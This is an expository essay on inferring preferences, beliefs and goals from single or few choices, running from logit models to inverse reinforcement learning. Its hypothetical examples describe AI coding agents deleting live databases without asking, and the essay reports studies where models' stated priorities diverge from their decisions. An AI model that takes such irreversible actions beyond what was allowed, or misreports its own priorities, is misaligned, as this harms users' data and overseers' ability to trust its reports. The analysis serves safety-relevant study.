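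How much a single choice reveals about the chosen option depends partly on the options that were rejected. In one example, a person chooses sweet X over sweets A and B. Each sweet has a utility of 1 or 2, with a 40% prior chance of 2. Updating the probabilities of all eight possible combinations of utilities raises the probability that X has a utility of 2 from 40% to about 56%. If A had been the only alternative, the probability would have risen to only 51%. If every option had included X, it would have stayed at 40%.

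Jern and colleagues gave 85 students cards showing 47 such choices and asked them to sort the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. Half the students saw choices between sweets. The others saw choices between sets of electric shocks and judged how well the person tolerated X. The students' average ranking correlated with the model's at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. The choice they ranked as the strongest evidence was taking X alone over four other single sweets. Taking a bag of four sweets that included X over a bag with one sweet was weak evidence, since the person may have wanted more sweets.

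In another of their experiments, 30 people judged that someone who had made the same choice several times probably liked X more than someone who had made it once. This inference makes sense only if choices are noisy, because if people always took the option they liked best, repeating a choice would add no information about how much they liked it.

The choosers in these experiments were hypothetical, so the results show how people reason from a choice, not how often they are right. The participants also knew that sweets are usually pleasant and shocks are not. An observer knows much less about what an unfamiliar AI system prefers, and may assume that it shares human preferences.

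The logit model can also overestimate the evidence when options are near-duplicates. Jern and colleagues discuss the standard example of a commuter who drives instead of taking a red bus. If an identical blue bus is also available, the model's estimate of how much the commuter likes driving rises, although the commuter has turned down nothing new. An AI agent choosing among dozens of commands that do almost the same thing would create the same problem.

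The number of options limits how much an observer can learn from one choice. If an agent picks one of K options, the observer's uncertainty about which one it will pick is at most log₂ K bits, and reaches that level only when all K seem equally likely. The observer learns about the agent's utilities only by seeing which option it takes, so the average amount learned can't exceed that uncertainty. On average, a choice between two options provides at most 1 bit, and a choice from eight provides at most 3.

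Noise further reduces the information a choice provides. In the file-deletion example, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about what the agent will do. About 0.84 bits would remain even if the observer knew the agent's utilities, because the agent is erratic. The choice therefore provides only about 0.16 bits about whether the agent is hasty or careful.

Ten outcomes can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so identifying an agent's ranking takes about 22 bits of information if all rankings are equally likely. Learning which outcome the agent likes best provides at most 3.3 of those bits. A full ranking of the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used would take nearly 3,800 bits. Real preferences have patterns that reduce these totals, but the observer has to know or assume the patterns.

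The limit of log₂ K bits applies to the average, so a surprising choice can provide more. If the observer gave an action a 1% chance and the agent takes it, the choice can provide up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. An unexpected deletion may be much more informative than an expected refusal, unless the agent acted by mistake or misunderstood the situation.

### Choices from a continuous range

A choice from a continuous range can be more informative because it has many more possible answers. Someone dividing $10 between two uses to the nearest cent has 1,001 options, so the division can provide up to about 10 bits of information.

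It can also reveal a rate of exchange. Take the Monday purchase from the earlier example, when apples cost $1, pears cost $2, and the buyer spent $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. Suppose, for simplicity, that the shop sells fractions of a fruit and that the buyer's utility changes smoothly. If a little more pear had been worth more to the buyer than twice as much apple, the buyer would have done better to buy slightly more pear and less apple. If it had been worth less, the opposite change would have been better. So at this point the two must balance:

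(extra utility of a pear) / (extra utility of an apple) = $2 / $1 = 2.

The buyer took both fruits, so we can write an equation setting the value of an extra pear equal to that of two extra apples. A yes-or-no choice would give only an inequality. The equation holds only near the basket the buyer took, and it doesn't fix the utility of an extra apple or an extra pear, which depends on how much the buyer values another dollar. If the buyer had spent everything on pears, we would know only that an extra pear was worth at least two extra apples.

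An AI agent might divide an hour of computing time between finishing a task and checking its backups. If it spends 50 minutes on the task and 10 on the checks, and this split is optimal according to its own preferences, then one more minute was worth about the same to it in either use. We would learn much less if we only saw it agree to check the backups.

A strong enough assumption can turn one such choice into an entire utility function. Economists often use the form

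u = a × ln(apples) + (1 − a) × ln(pears),

which implies that the buyer always spends a fraction a of the budget on apples. The buyer on Monday spent $2 of the $10 on apples, so a = 0.2, and the utility function is *identified*. But a buyer who always wants exactly two pears with each apple would have made the same purchase. If the price of pears fell to $1, the formula predicts 2 apples and 8 pears, while the other buyer would take about 3.3 apples and 6.7 pears. Monday's purchase doesn't favour either prediction. The precision comes from the formula, and a second choice at different prices would be needed to test it.

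Good background knowledge can substitute for a formula. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people each make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of their later choices from the 13 earlier ones and 71% from the written instructions. With only two of the earlier choices, it did as well as with the instructions.

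The model has learned a great deal about how people choose, and some of the lottery pairs had an obviously better option, so it would have predicted many answers correctly without any information about the individual. Its predictions therefore don't show that two choices reveal a person's whole attitude to risk. Two choices may be enough to adjust a good prior, but no comparable prior exists for an AI system facing a decision unlike any that researchers have studied.

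### Separating beliefs from utilities

So far the observer has known what each option would lead to and has assumed that the agent knew too. When the outcome is uncertain, the observer also needs to know the agent's beliefs. Preference inference usually assumes that people choose near-optimally, and *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans et al., 2015) lists false beliefs among the reasons they depart from this.

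Suppose an agent gives up the status quo for a gamble. Set the utility of winning at 1 and the utility of losing at 0, and let p be the agent's probability of winning. The gamble's expected utility is then p, so if the agent maximises expected utility, taking the gamble implies

u(status quo) ≤ p.

If the agent believed that p was 0.2, the utility of the status quo is at most 0.2, so the agent considered the status quo little better than losing. If it believed that p was 0.9, the bound is 0.9, which excludes only very cautious agents. If nothing is known about p, the bound could be as high as 1, so the choice places no limit on the utility.

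A prior can help a little. Suppose every value of p and of u(status quo) between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the two are independent. If the agent takes the gamble, the observer can rule out every combination in which u(status quo) is greater than p. The expected value of u(status quo) then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and that of p rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The observer has learned that the agent was probably somewhat reckless and somewhat optimistic, but can't tell how much each contributed to the decision.

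In a 1926 essay, the philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to separate the two. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs his method in four steps, which we can apply to the coding agent and its three outcomes: Finish, Stop and Loss.

1. Find an event that the agent doesn't care about and considers as likely as not. Suppose the agent prefers Finish to Loss, but is indifferent between "Finish if the coin lands heads, Loss if tails" and the same gamble with the outcomes swapped. It must then give heads a probability of 0.5, because any other probability would make one of the gambles better.
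2. Use the coin to compare differences in utility. If the agent is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, give the same derivation.
3. Build a scale. Set Finish at 1 and Loss at 0, and look for an outcome that the agent ranks equal to a coin toss between them. Its utility is 0.5. A toss between that outcome and Finish leads to an outcome with a utility of 0.75, and so on.
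4. Use the scale to measure other beliefs. Offer the agent "Finish if the database is a test copy, Loss if it is live". If it ranks this equal to the outcome with a utility of 0.75, it believes with probability 0.75 that the database is a test copy.

The last step works because the utilities are already known, which leaves only the probability to solve for. But every step requires the observer to find a point of indifference, which usually takes several choices. Ramsey's method therefore can't determine both utilities and probabilities from a single decision. The method could help if the observer had measured the agent's utilities beforehand and they hadn't changed since.

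The method also requires the agent to maximise expected utility, as *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) points out. An agent that dislikes risk for its own sake would give up less for the database gamble, and anyone using the formula would mistake that dislike for doubt. According to Bradley, Ramsey considered expected-utility maximisation only "a useful approximation to the truth".

Ramsey wanted to infer beliefs from choices because he doubted that people could reliably judge by introspection how strongly they believe something. Researchers can ask a language model for a probability and see whether it helps explain the model's decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) with four kinds of medical decision, involving heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They asked each model for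 the probability that a patient was ill. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

They then fitted the logit rule to the answers to estimate the disutilities of a false alarm, a missed illness and deferring. Since the rule measures disutilities only in units of noise, they reported ratios.

To see what a known belief adds, leave out the option to defer. With an illness probability of p, diagnosing illness has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), and ruling it out has an expected cost of p × (cost of a missed illness). A model that minimises expected cost should diagnose illness when

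p ≥ (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed illness).

If an AI system diagnoses illness when it believes the probability of illness is 0.2, it must treat a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. We can infer this bound from the choice only because we know the system's belief. Finding the exact ratio requires decisions at many different probabilities.

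The table shows how often the models' decisions matched the ones implied by their probabilities and by three sets of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted after the model saw its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
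| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Some models also deferred in almost every case, which is an easy pattern to fit. Even so, the results give good reason not to rely on a model's own account of its priorities, especially since asking it about a specific case didn't generally help.

The last column looks encouraging, but models deferred less often when they saw a probability in the prompt, so the costs that best explained their decisions changed as well. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this by giving the models the true probabilities and predicting how much their decisions would improve. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26 when the costs were kept fixed and 0.75 when they were allowed to change. An observer who asks an agent for a probability just before an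 important decision may therefore change the decision. Asking a separate copy avoids this, if the observer has a saved copy and a record of the evidence.

It's less clear whether the copy's answer matches the belief behind the original choice. Adding random errors of about 10% to the stated probabilities changed the median cost ratios by no more than 2.5%. But those estimates drew on many decisions, so the errors could largely cancel, which can't happen with a single decision.

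A systematic difference is harder to handle because averaging doesn't remove it. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) looked for one in six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone, then presented the same evidence with various costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. The models changed their probabilities when the costs appeared, even though the costs had no bearing on how likely the event was. Their decisions also often conflicted with the probabilities they had just stated. Fine-tuning substantially reduced both problems, and the paper describes earlier evidence that frontier models are fairly, though not perfectly, coherent.

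Suppose a model puts the probability of illness at 0.2 when it sees only the evidence, but the stakes raise its estimate to 0.5 by the time it decides to flag the patient as ill. An observer using the 0.2 would conclude that the model treats a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. The decision would show only that it treats a missed illness as at least as bad as a false alarm.

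## What irreversible, high-stakes decisions reveal

If one of the options is irreversible, an observer has to know what the agent expected to learn later, as well as what it believed when it chose. An agent may turn down an action it would otherwise take, because it wants to learn more before doing something it can't undo.

### When the agent can wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that people deciding whether to build on a wilderness nobody could restore should be slower to build if they may later learn what the land is worth undeveloped. This holds even if they don't mind risk, because building now throws away the chance to use that knowledge. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year. The extra value of keeping the decision open is called *option value*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body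 that advises on economic policy, notes that the effect requires an opportunity to gather new information as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

Suppose an agent can take an irreversible action that is equally likely to have a utility of +10 or −8. Never acting has a utility of 0. The agent can also wait to learn which utility the action would have before deciding, but waiting lowers its total utility by 1.

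| | If the action would turn out well | If it would turn out badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | +10 | −8 | +1 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | +9 | −1 | +4 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected utility will wait, because it values acting at once at +1 but values waiting more. An observer who thinks the agent was choosing between acting and never acting would wrongly conclude that it values the action at less than 0.

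A little algebra shows how much an observer can infer from the delay. Let p be the probability that the action turns out well, G the gain if it does, L the loss if it doesn't, and c the cost of waiting. Acting now is worth pG − (1 − p)L. Waiting is worth pG − c, because the agent still gets the gain when the news is good and avoids the loss when it is bad. The gain appears in both expressions and cancels out, so waiting is better than acting whenever

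c < (1 − p) × L.

In the example, the agent waits because 1 is less than 0.5 × 8 = 4. It would also wait if the possible gain were 1,000 instead of 10, so its choice to wait sets no upper limit on how much it wants the good outcome. The observer learns only that the agent would rather accept the delay than risk the loss. The size of the gain matters if delay reduces it, for example because a competitor may get there first.

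*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two quantities that economists have called "option value." One is the net benefit of postponing the action when the agent will learn something, which is 4 − 1 = 3 in this example. The other is the value of the information to an agent that will wait anyway. Without the information, that agent would lose 1 by waiting and then face the same gamble, worth 1, for a total of 0, so the information is worth 4 − 0 = 4. An observer who sees the agent wait can infer that the net benefit of waiting is positive, but not how large it is.

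An agent that takes an irreversible action without waiting reveals more. By the same inequality, it must value the possible loss at no more than c / (1 − p). Suppose a coding agent could have asked its user before deleting a database, and thought there was a 10% chance that the user needed the data. If it deletes the database without asking, that single decision shows that it treats losing needed data as at most ten times as bad as asking a question, which would be an alarming ranking.

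This inference holds only if the agent knew that the deletion was permanent, that it could ask, and that the answer would settle the matter. Waiting can also be irreversible, as when an offer expires at midnight. If the agent can't learn anything before then, the choice is between acting and never acting, and a refusal shows that it didn't prefer to act.

### The same gamble once or a hundred times

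Offering an agent a similar decision many times would give an observer more evidence, but if the agent knows about the repetition, this can change what it is choosing. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson describes offering some colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but was willing to take a hundred such bets. Over a hundred tosses, the expected gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 2,300.

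Samuelson thought the colleague had made a mistake. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Then, whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, the colleague would rather not take the last one, and so prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, the colleague prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. An expected-utility maximiser who accepts the series must therefore be willing to accept a single bet at some of those levels.

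The colleague's answers make sense, however, for someone who judges the total result as a gain or a loss and gives each dollar lost 2.5 times the weight of a dollar gained. The value of one toss is then

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25,

so this person refuses it. Two tosses together yield a gain of $400 a quarter of the time, a gain of $100 half the time, and a loss of $200 a quarter of the time. Their value is

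0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = +25,

so the same person accepts them. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler made this calculation in 1995. The person's attitude to gains and losses is the same in both cases, but an observer who saw only the repeated bet would underestimate how strongly the person avoids losses in a single one.

Experiments suggest that people often choose differently when they will play a gamble once than when they will play it repeatedly. In 1987 the psychologists Gideon Keren and Willem Wagenaar reported that some standard violations of expected utility theory, such as giving extra weight to a guaranteed prize, weakened when people expected to play a gamble repeatedly. A utility function that fits repeated gambles well may therefore be a worse fit for the single decision the observer wants to predict.

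Repetition doesn't necessarily affect a language model this way. If an experimenter puts each question in a new conversation, the model has no record of the other trials, so each one looks like a single gamble. The problem returns if the model makes a hundred similar decisions in one session, or if it is told in its prompt that its answer will apply to thousands of users. It may then choose based on the total result, as Samuelson's colleague did.

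### Decisions that change the chooser

Having a child, emigrating or converting to a religion can change what a person wants. In a 2006 essay, Edna Ullmann-Margalit called these *big decisions*. Such a decision transforms a person's central beliefs and desires, and the person makes it knowing that it cannot be reversed. Ullmann-Margalit describes an Old Person who chooses and a New Person who lives with the result and may evaluate it by different standards. It is unclear which standards a rational chooser should use.

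The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a further difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). People who have never had a child can't know what having one will be like for them, so they may be unable to assign the outcome a utility. Paul suggests that they can choose based on whether they want to discover that new life. If they do, an observer may mistake the value they place on discovering it for the value they place on parenthood. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied that people can treat their future utilities as uncertain and use other people's experiences to estimate them.

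These arguments make such decisions harder to interpret, but a choice can still reveal the preferences that produced it. Suppose someone emigrates because they give emigrating a utility of 7 and staying at home a utility of 5. After a few years abroad, they would give emigrating 3 and staying 6. Their later regret reveals what they prefer now, but it doesn't make it wrong to infer from their departure that they preferred emigrating when they left. An observer shouldn't, however, use that inference to predict what they will do next.

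An AI system could face a similar decision if it helped select its own training data. Once the training changed the system's preferences, its later approval of that selection would be evidence only about the new preferences.

### Learning from people who each choose once

Economists often study decisions that each person makes only once, and they compensate by observing many people. Suppose an employer offers 100 departing workers either cash now or a series of yearly payments. The *break-even rate* is the yearly discount rate at which the two options are worth the same, and here it is 10%. If 60 people take the cash, about 60% of the group discount the future by more than 10% a year. Another 100 people get a smaller cash offer with a break-even rate of 20%, and 30 of them take it. So about 30% of people have discount rates above 20%, and about another 30% are between 10% and 20%.

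This says little about any particular worker, but it begins to show how discount rates vary across the group. It works only if both sets of 100 have the same distribution of preferences, so economists look for offers that differ for reasons unrelated to what people want.

The US military made offers of this kind in the early 1990s, when it cut its active force from about 1.9 million people to 1.5 million. Mid-career personnel who agreed to leave could take a lump sum or an annuity. An enlisted member at pay grade E-5 with nine years' service could have $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for 18 years, about $67,000 in total. The two options were worth the same at a discount rate of 18.9%, and almost 95% of the leavers in this group took the lump sum.

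Pleeter and Warner (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, analysed the choices of more than 65,000 leavers, whose break-even rates varied with length of service and tax. They assumed that discount rates follow a bell curve whose centre depends on characteristics such as age and education. The curve that best matched people's choices gave average rates of 10.4% for officers and 35.4% for enlisted personnel, according to Horowitz, Tate and Warner (2017), in *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments*. With a log-normal curve, which rules out negative discount rates, the averages rose to 18.7% and 53.6%.

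The averages depend so much on the assumed curve because the offers covered a narrow range of break-even rates, from 19% to 24% after tax. More than 90% of enlisted leavers took the lump sum, so most must have had discount rates above roughly that range, but their choices reveal very little about how far above.

The people who chose to leave may also have differed from those who stayed, so Pleeter and Warner modelled the decision to leave together with the choice of payment. Without this correction, the average for officers would have been about 18% instead of 10.4%.

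Their estimates measure impatience only if people took the cash because they were impatient. *Measuring Time Preferences*, a review by Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), concludes that choices between money now and money later also reflect other factors. The military announced its programme suddenly, during a recession, and many leavers may have needed money until they found another job.

A later choice by military personnel supports this explanation. Simon, Warner and Pleeter (2015), in *Discounting, Cognition, and Financial Awareness*, studied people who were not yet leaving the military and could take $30,000 during their fifteenth year of service in return for a less generous pension. They estimated discount rates of about 7% for enlisted personnel and between 2% and 4.3% for officers. Inflation explains about 3 percentage points of the difference from the earlier estimates, but the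 earlier rate for enlisted personnel is still more than four times as high. Horowitz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the circumstances of the two choices. Pooling tens of thousands of people doesn't remove the effect of a circumstance they all share.

In a survey of people in the later study, more than 90% of those who kept the better pension thought they had chosen correctly, compared with about 60% of those who took the $30,000. The people who regretted taking the money were less aware of how the pensions differed and had more financial difficulties. Some of them had probably misunderstood the offer, in which case their choices don't reveal how they valued what they actually gave up.

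### Using outcomes to separate beliefs from preferences

Car insurance choices can help when beliefs are unknown, although the stakes are smaller and the decisions are reversible. A policy's *deductible* is the part of each claim that the policyholder pays. Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, studied all 105,800 people who took out a first policy with one Israeli insurer between November 1994 and October 1999. On average, a customer could pay $55 more for a policy with a lower deductible and save $182 on each claim. This is worthwhile for a risk-neutral customer only if they expect at least 55/182, or about 0.3, claims a year. Customers made an average of 0.245 claims a year, yet 18% paid for the lower deductible.

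These customers may have disliked risk, or they may have expected more accidents than average. To separate the two explanations, Cohen and Einav used the claims customers later made. They assumed that customers know their own claim rates, that claims arrive at random at those rates, and that choosing a lower deductible doesn't make people drive less carefully. Under these assumptions, the company's claim records show how claim rates vary across customers, and the choice of deductible then provides information about risk aversion.

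In their model, a customer prefers the lower deductible if

r > ( extra premium / (λ × saving per claim) − 1 ) / average deductible,

where λ is the customer's yearly claim rate and r measures how strongly the customer dislikes risk. The insurer's usual formula implies that a $182 saving goes with deductibles of about $273 and $455, which average $364. For someone who expects 0.2 claims a year, the threshold is therefore

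(55 / (0.2 × 182) − 1) / 364 ≈ 0.0014 per dollar.

If we approximate utility with a quadratic curve, a person at this threshold would be indifferent to a coin toss that wins $100 or loses about $88. Choosing the lower deductible suggests that this customer is at least that risk averse. But someone who expects more than about 0.3 claims a year might make the same choice without disliking risk.

To estimate how risk aversion varies, Cohen and Einav also needed similar people to face different prices. The insurer had experimented with its prices for six months and had changed an upper limit on deductibles several times. Customers who bought policies just before and just after a change had similar characteristics, which makes it more plausible that their preferences were similar too.

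The typical customer was almost neutral about bets of around $100, but a minority strongly disliked risk. Someone with the average level of risk aversion would be indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $56. With a different utility function, the loss would be about $77. The average is sensitive to modeling assumptions because it depends heavily on the most risk-averse customers, and Cohen and Einav had to assume a shape for that end of the distribution.

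Even a study of more than 100,000 choices could not determine how one person's attitude to risk changes with wealth. As the study points out, that would require seeing the same person choose several times at different levels of wealth. Pooling choices across people can show how they differ, but not the shape of any individual's utility function.

### When earlier outcomes change the choice

The television show *Deal or No Deal* offers much larger stakes and leaves less doubt about contestants' beliefs. A contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases, which in the Dutch edition contain prizes from €0.01 to €5 million. In each round, the contestant opens some of the other briefcases, and a screen shows the prizes that remain. A "banker" then offers to buy the contestant's briefcase. The contestant can accept, which ends the game, or refuse and open more briefcases.

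In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) analysed the decisions of 151 contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Each contestant played only once but could face up to nine offers. The researchers assumed that contestants knew the odds, could predict the banker's behaviour and compared the current offer with the likely offers in the next round. They also assumed that all contestants within a country had the same preferences, apart from random errors. They report that modelling contestants as looking further ahead made little difference to the expected-utility estimates.

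In round 7, a Dutch contestant named Frank opened the briefcase with the last large prize, and the average remaining prize fell from €102,006 to €2,508. In round 9, he turned down €6,000 for an equal chance of €10 or €10,000, worth €5,005 on average, and won €10. An observer who saw only this decision would conclude that Frank enjoys risk.

The other games suggest that Frank may instead have gambled because of his earlier loss, and might have taken the €6,000 if the game had started with those two briefcases. Dutch contestants accepted 31% of offers when their luck had been neither very good nor very bad, but only 25% after very good luck and 14% after very bad luck. The German and American games followed the same pattern. Unlucky contestants also had less money at stake, but in classroom versions of the game, multiplying all the prizes by ten made little difference to students' choices.

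A standard expected-utility model, in which only the possible final amounts matter, correctly predicted 76% of the Dutch decisions. The researchers then tried *prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and give losses more weight. A version in which the reference point adjusts slowly to good or bad luck predicted 85%. Someone in Frank's position still compares every offer with the large prizes already lost, so even €6,000 feels like a loss. Post and colleagues don't claim to have refuted expected utility theory, since a utility function that depended on earlier outcomes might also fit.

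No single game could have shown this pattern, because each contestant experiences only one sequence of luck. Pooling the games worked well because luck was random, so lucky and unlucky contestants probably had similar preferences beforehand. The pattern also shows that two people facing the same final gamble can be making different decisions if their earlier luck differed.

### Differences between people and random error

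People who choose differently may want different things, or they may want the same thing and sometimes choose at random. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) had to separate these possibilities in a study of hypothetical choices between whole lives. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of life stories and picked the life they would prefer for themselves. Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time.

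At least two explanations fit that figure. Two people would agree in 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 61% of cases if everyone had the same preference but followed it only about 73% of the time. They would agree equally often if everyone followed their own preference perfectly but the population was split 73 to 27. One choice per person can't distinguish these explanations. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore showed one earlier pair again to each person who returned for a second survey, and used the answers to estimate how much of the disagreement was random.

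Many decisions can't be repeated even once, so economists have to assume how much randomness there is in the choices. Post and colleagues, for example, assumed that all contestants in a country had the same preferences and attributed the remaining differences in their choices to error.

### What pooling would require for AI systems

Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 occasions on which AI agents decided whether to delete something permanently. If all the agents ran on the same model, the records are more like 1,000 observations of one chooser in different situations than observations of 1,000 choosers with different preferences. This makes it easier to infer what that model prefers, because there are few individual differences to separate from random error, but the records don't show how preferences vary across AI systems.

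Agents that share weights may also share mistakes. If a model tends to mistake live databases for test copies, hundreds of its instances may delete live databases for the same reason. The pooled records would seem to show that the model doesn't care about data, and collecting more of them would make the observer more confident in that wrong conclusion.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra observations. If the errors in any two of n decisions have a correlation of ρ, those decisions provide as much information about the average as

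n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 decisions are worth only about 5 independent decisions, and a million decisions would also be worth about 5. Post and colleagues dealt with a smaller version of this problem by allowing for correlated errors within each contestant's game. They still had 151 separate contestants, whereas a developer studying one model may have only one independent unit, however many instances are running.

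The developer would also need the options to vary for reasons unrelated to how the agents behave. An insurer can change its own prices, but companies, not the developer, decide how much access to give their agents. A company that gives an agent access to a live database may also be more likely to tell it to work quickly and not ask questions. If agents with more access delete more data, the cause may be the instructions rather than the access.

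Records of outcomes could help estimate agents' beliefs, as the insurance claims did for drivers. A developer could check how often deletions in similar situations destroyed something important, and assume that the agents knew the risk. Cohen and Einav could argue that drivers know something about their own driving, but an agent in an unfamiliar system may have no comparable experience, so its estimate could be far from the true rate.

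Pooling different models would provide more variety, but there are few leading developers, and their models learn from much of the same text. It would also give the developer a distribution of preferences across models, when the question is usually about one model. The distribution could still serve as a prior for interpreting a single decision. For example, if nine out of ten comparable models were careful about deletion, a new model that deleted something once would still probably be careful, under the logit assumptions used earlier. That conclusion depends on how similar the new model is to the other ten, and it is weakest when the new model has abilities or training that none of them had.

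## Inferring goals from one continuous run of behaviour

An agent may face an important decision only once, but it usually makes many smaller ones leading up to it. A coding agent that works for an afternoon might issue a thousand commands, one of which deletes the database. If the agent had the same goal throughout, the other 999 commands are evidence about that goal, and the observer doesn't have to repeat the decision or pool data from agents that may have different goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses such a sequence of actions to infer the reward an agent is pursuing.

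### States, actions and rewards

The method uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which includes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. It takes an *action*, which leads to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less the agent values later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

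The utility of a whole run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Assuming that the same reward function applies at every step is a strong assumption, but it turns a run of a thousand commands into a thousand related choices. Without it, an agent could have any ranking of complete runs, and the thousand commands would amount to one choice of one run, which is consistent with almost any preference. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that researchers also typically assume a stationary policy, meaning that the agent follows the same rule throughout. An agent that loses its instructions halfway through, as Summer Yue's email agent probably did, violates this second assumption.

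### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, however long the run, just as a constant utility function fits any set of purchases.

Ng and Russell also found exactly which rewards fit a given policy when rewards depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, P_π the table of probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a the same table for an agent that always takes action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

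(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists how much discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps following its policy. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy leads to better prospects. Setting R to zero makes the left side zero, so the condition always holds.

Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that fit by preferring ones that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they also preferred small rewards, which tend to be zero in most states. These preferences give a definite answer, but the agent's behaviour doesn't show that the answer is right.

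Noise in the agent's choices makes its goals slightly easier to infer. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that constant rewards no longer explain every possible behaviour if the agent follows a noisy version of the optimal policy. Under the logit choice rule, an agent with constant rewards would choose each action with equal probability, so a persistent tendency towards one action shows that it has some preference.

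However, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that a great deal of ambiguity remains. They consider an agent that applies the logit rule to the long-run value of each action, with a number λ setting how noisy it is. Suppose the observer knows λ, the discount factor, the environment and the exact policy. The observer can then choose *any* function v that assigns a number to each state, and the reward

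f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

will produce the observed policy. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The function v turns out to be the agent's long-run value for each state. An action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of where it leads, and the agent's choices depend only on the two combined.

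Suppose a coding agent is always either working on its task or checking its backups, and at each step it can stay in that state or switch. In either state, it chooses work for the next step 80% of the time. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the behaviour, so we can set the reward for continuing to work at 0. The table shows three sets of rewards that fit this behaviour equally well.

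| Long-run value of checking, compared with working | Keep working | Start checking | Keep checking | Go back to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 5 higher | 0 | −5.89 | −0.89 | +5 |
| 5 lower | 0 | +3.11 | −1.89 | −5 |

In the last row, an agent that is working gets 3.11 for starting a check, but this puts it in a state worth 5 less, or 4.5 less after discounting. Starting a check is therefore worse than continuing to work by 1.39, so under the logit rule the agent continues working 80% of the time. The other rows give the same difference. So the agent may like starting a check or strongly dislike it, and no amount of watching it in this environment will show which.

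This is because there are four rewards, but the policy contains only two independent probabilities, which leaves two numbers free. One is the harmless constant and the other is the difference in long-run value. With n states, n numbers remain free, however many actions there are.

The ambiguity matters if the environment changes. Suppose an engineer speeds up the checks so that an agent that starts one is back at work by the next step. The agent now compares only the immediate rewards of continuing to work and starting a check. Under the first row of the table, it would start a check 20% of the time, under the second 0.3% and under the third 96%. According to Cao and colleagues, many popular methods in effect choose the first row, because they treat the agent as if it ignored the future.

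### What removes the ambiguity

An observer could tell which row is right by watching the agent with the faster checks, or by watching a second agent with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0, which would care only about immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that, in general, two discount factors or two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this condition into a calculation that an observer can carry out on the transition probabilities.

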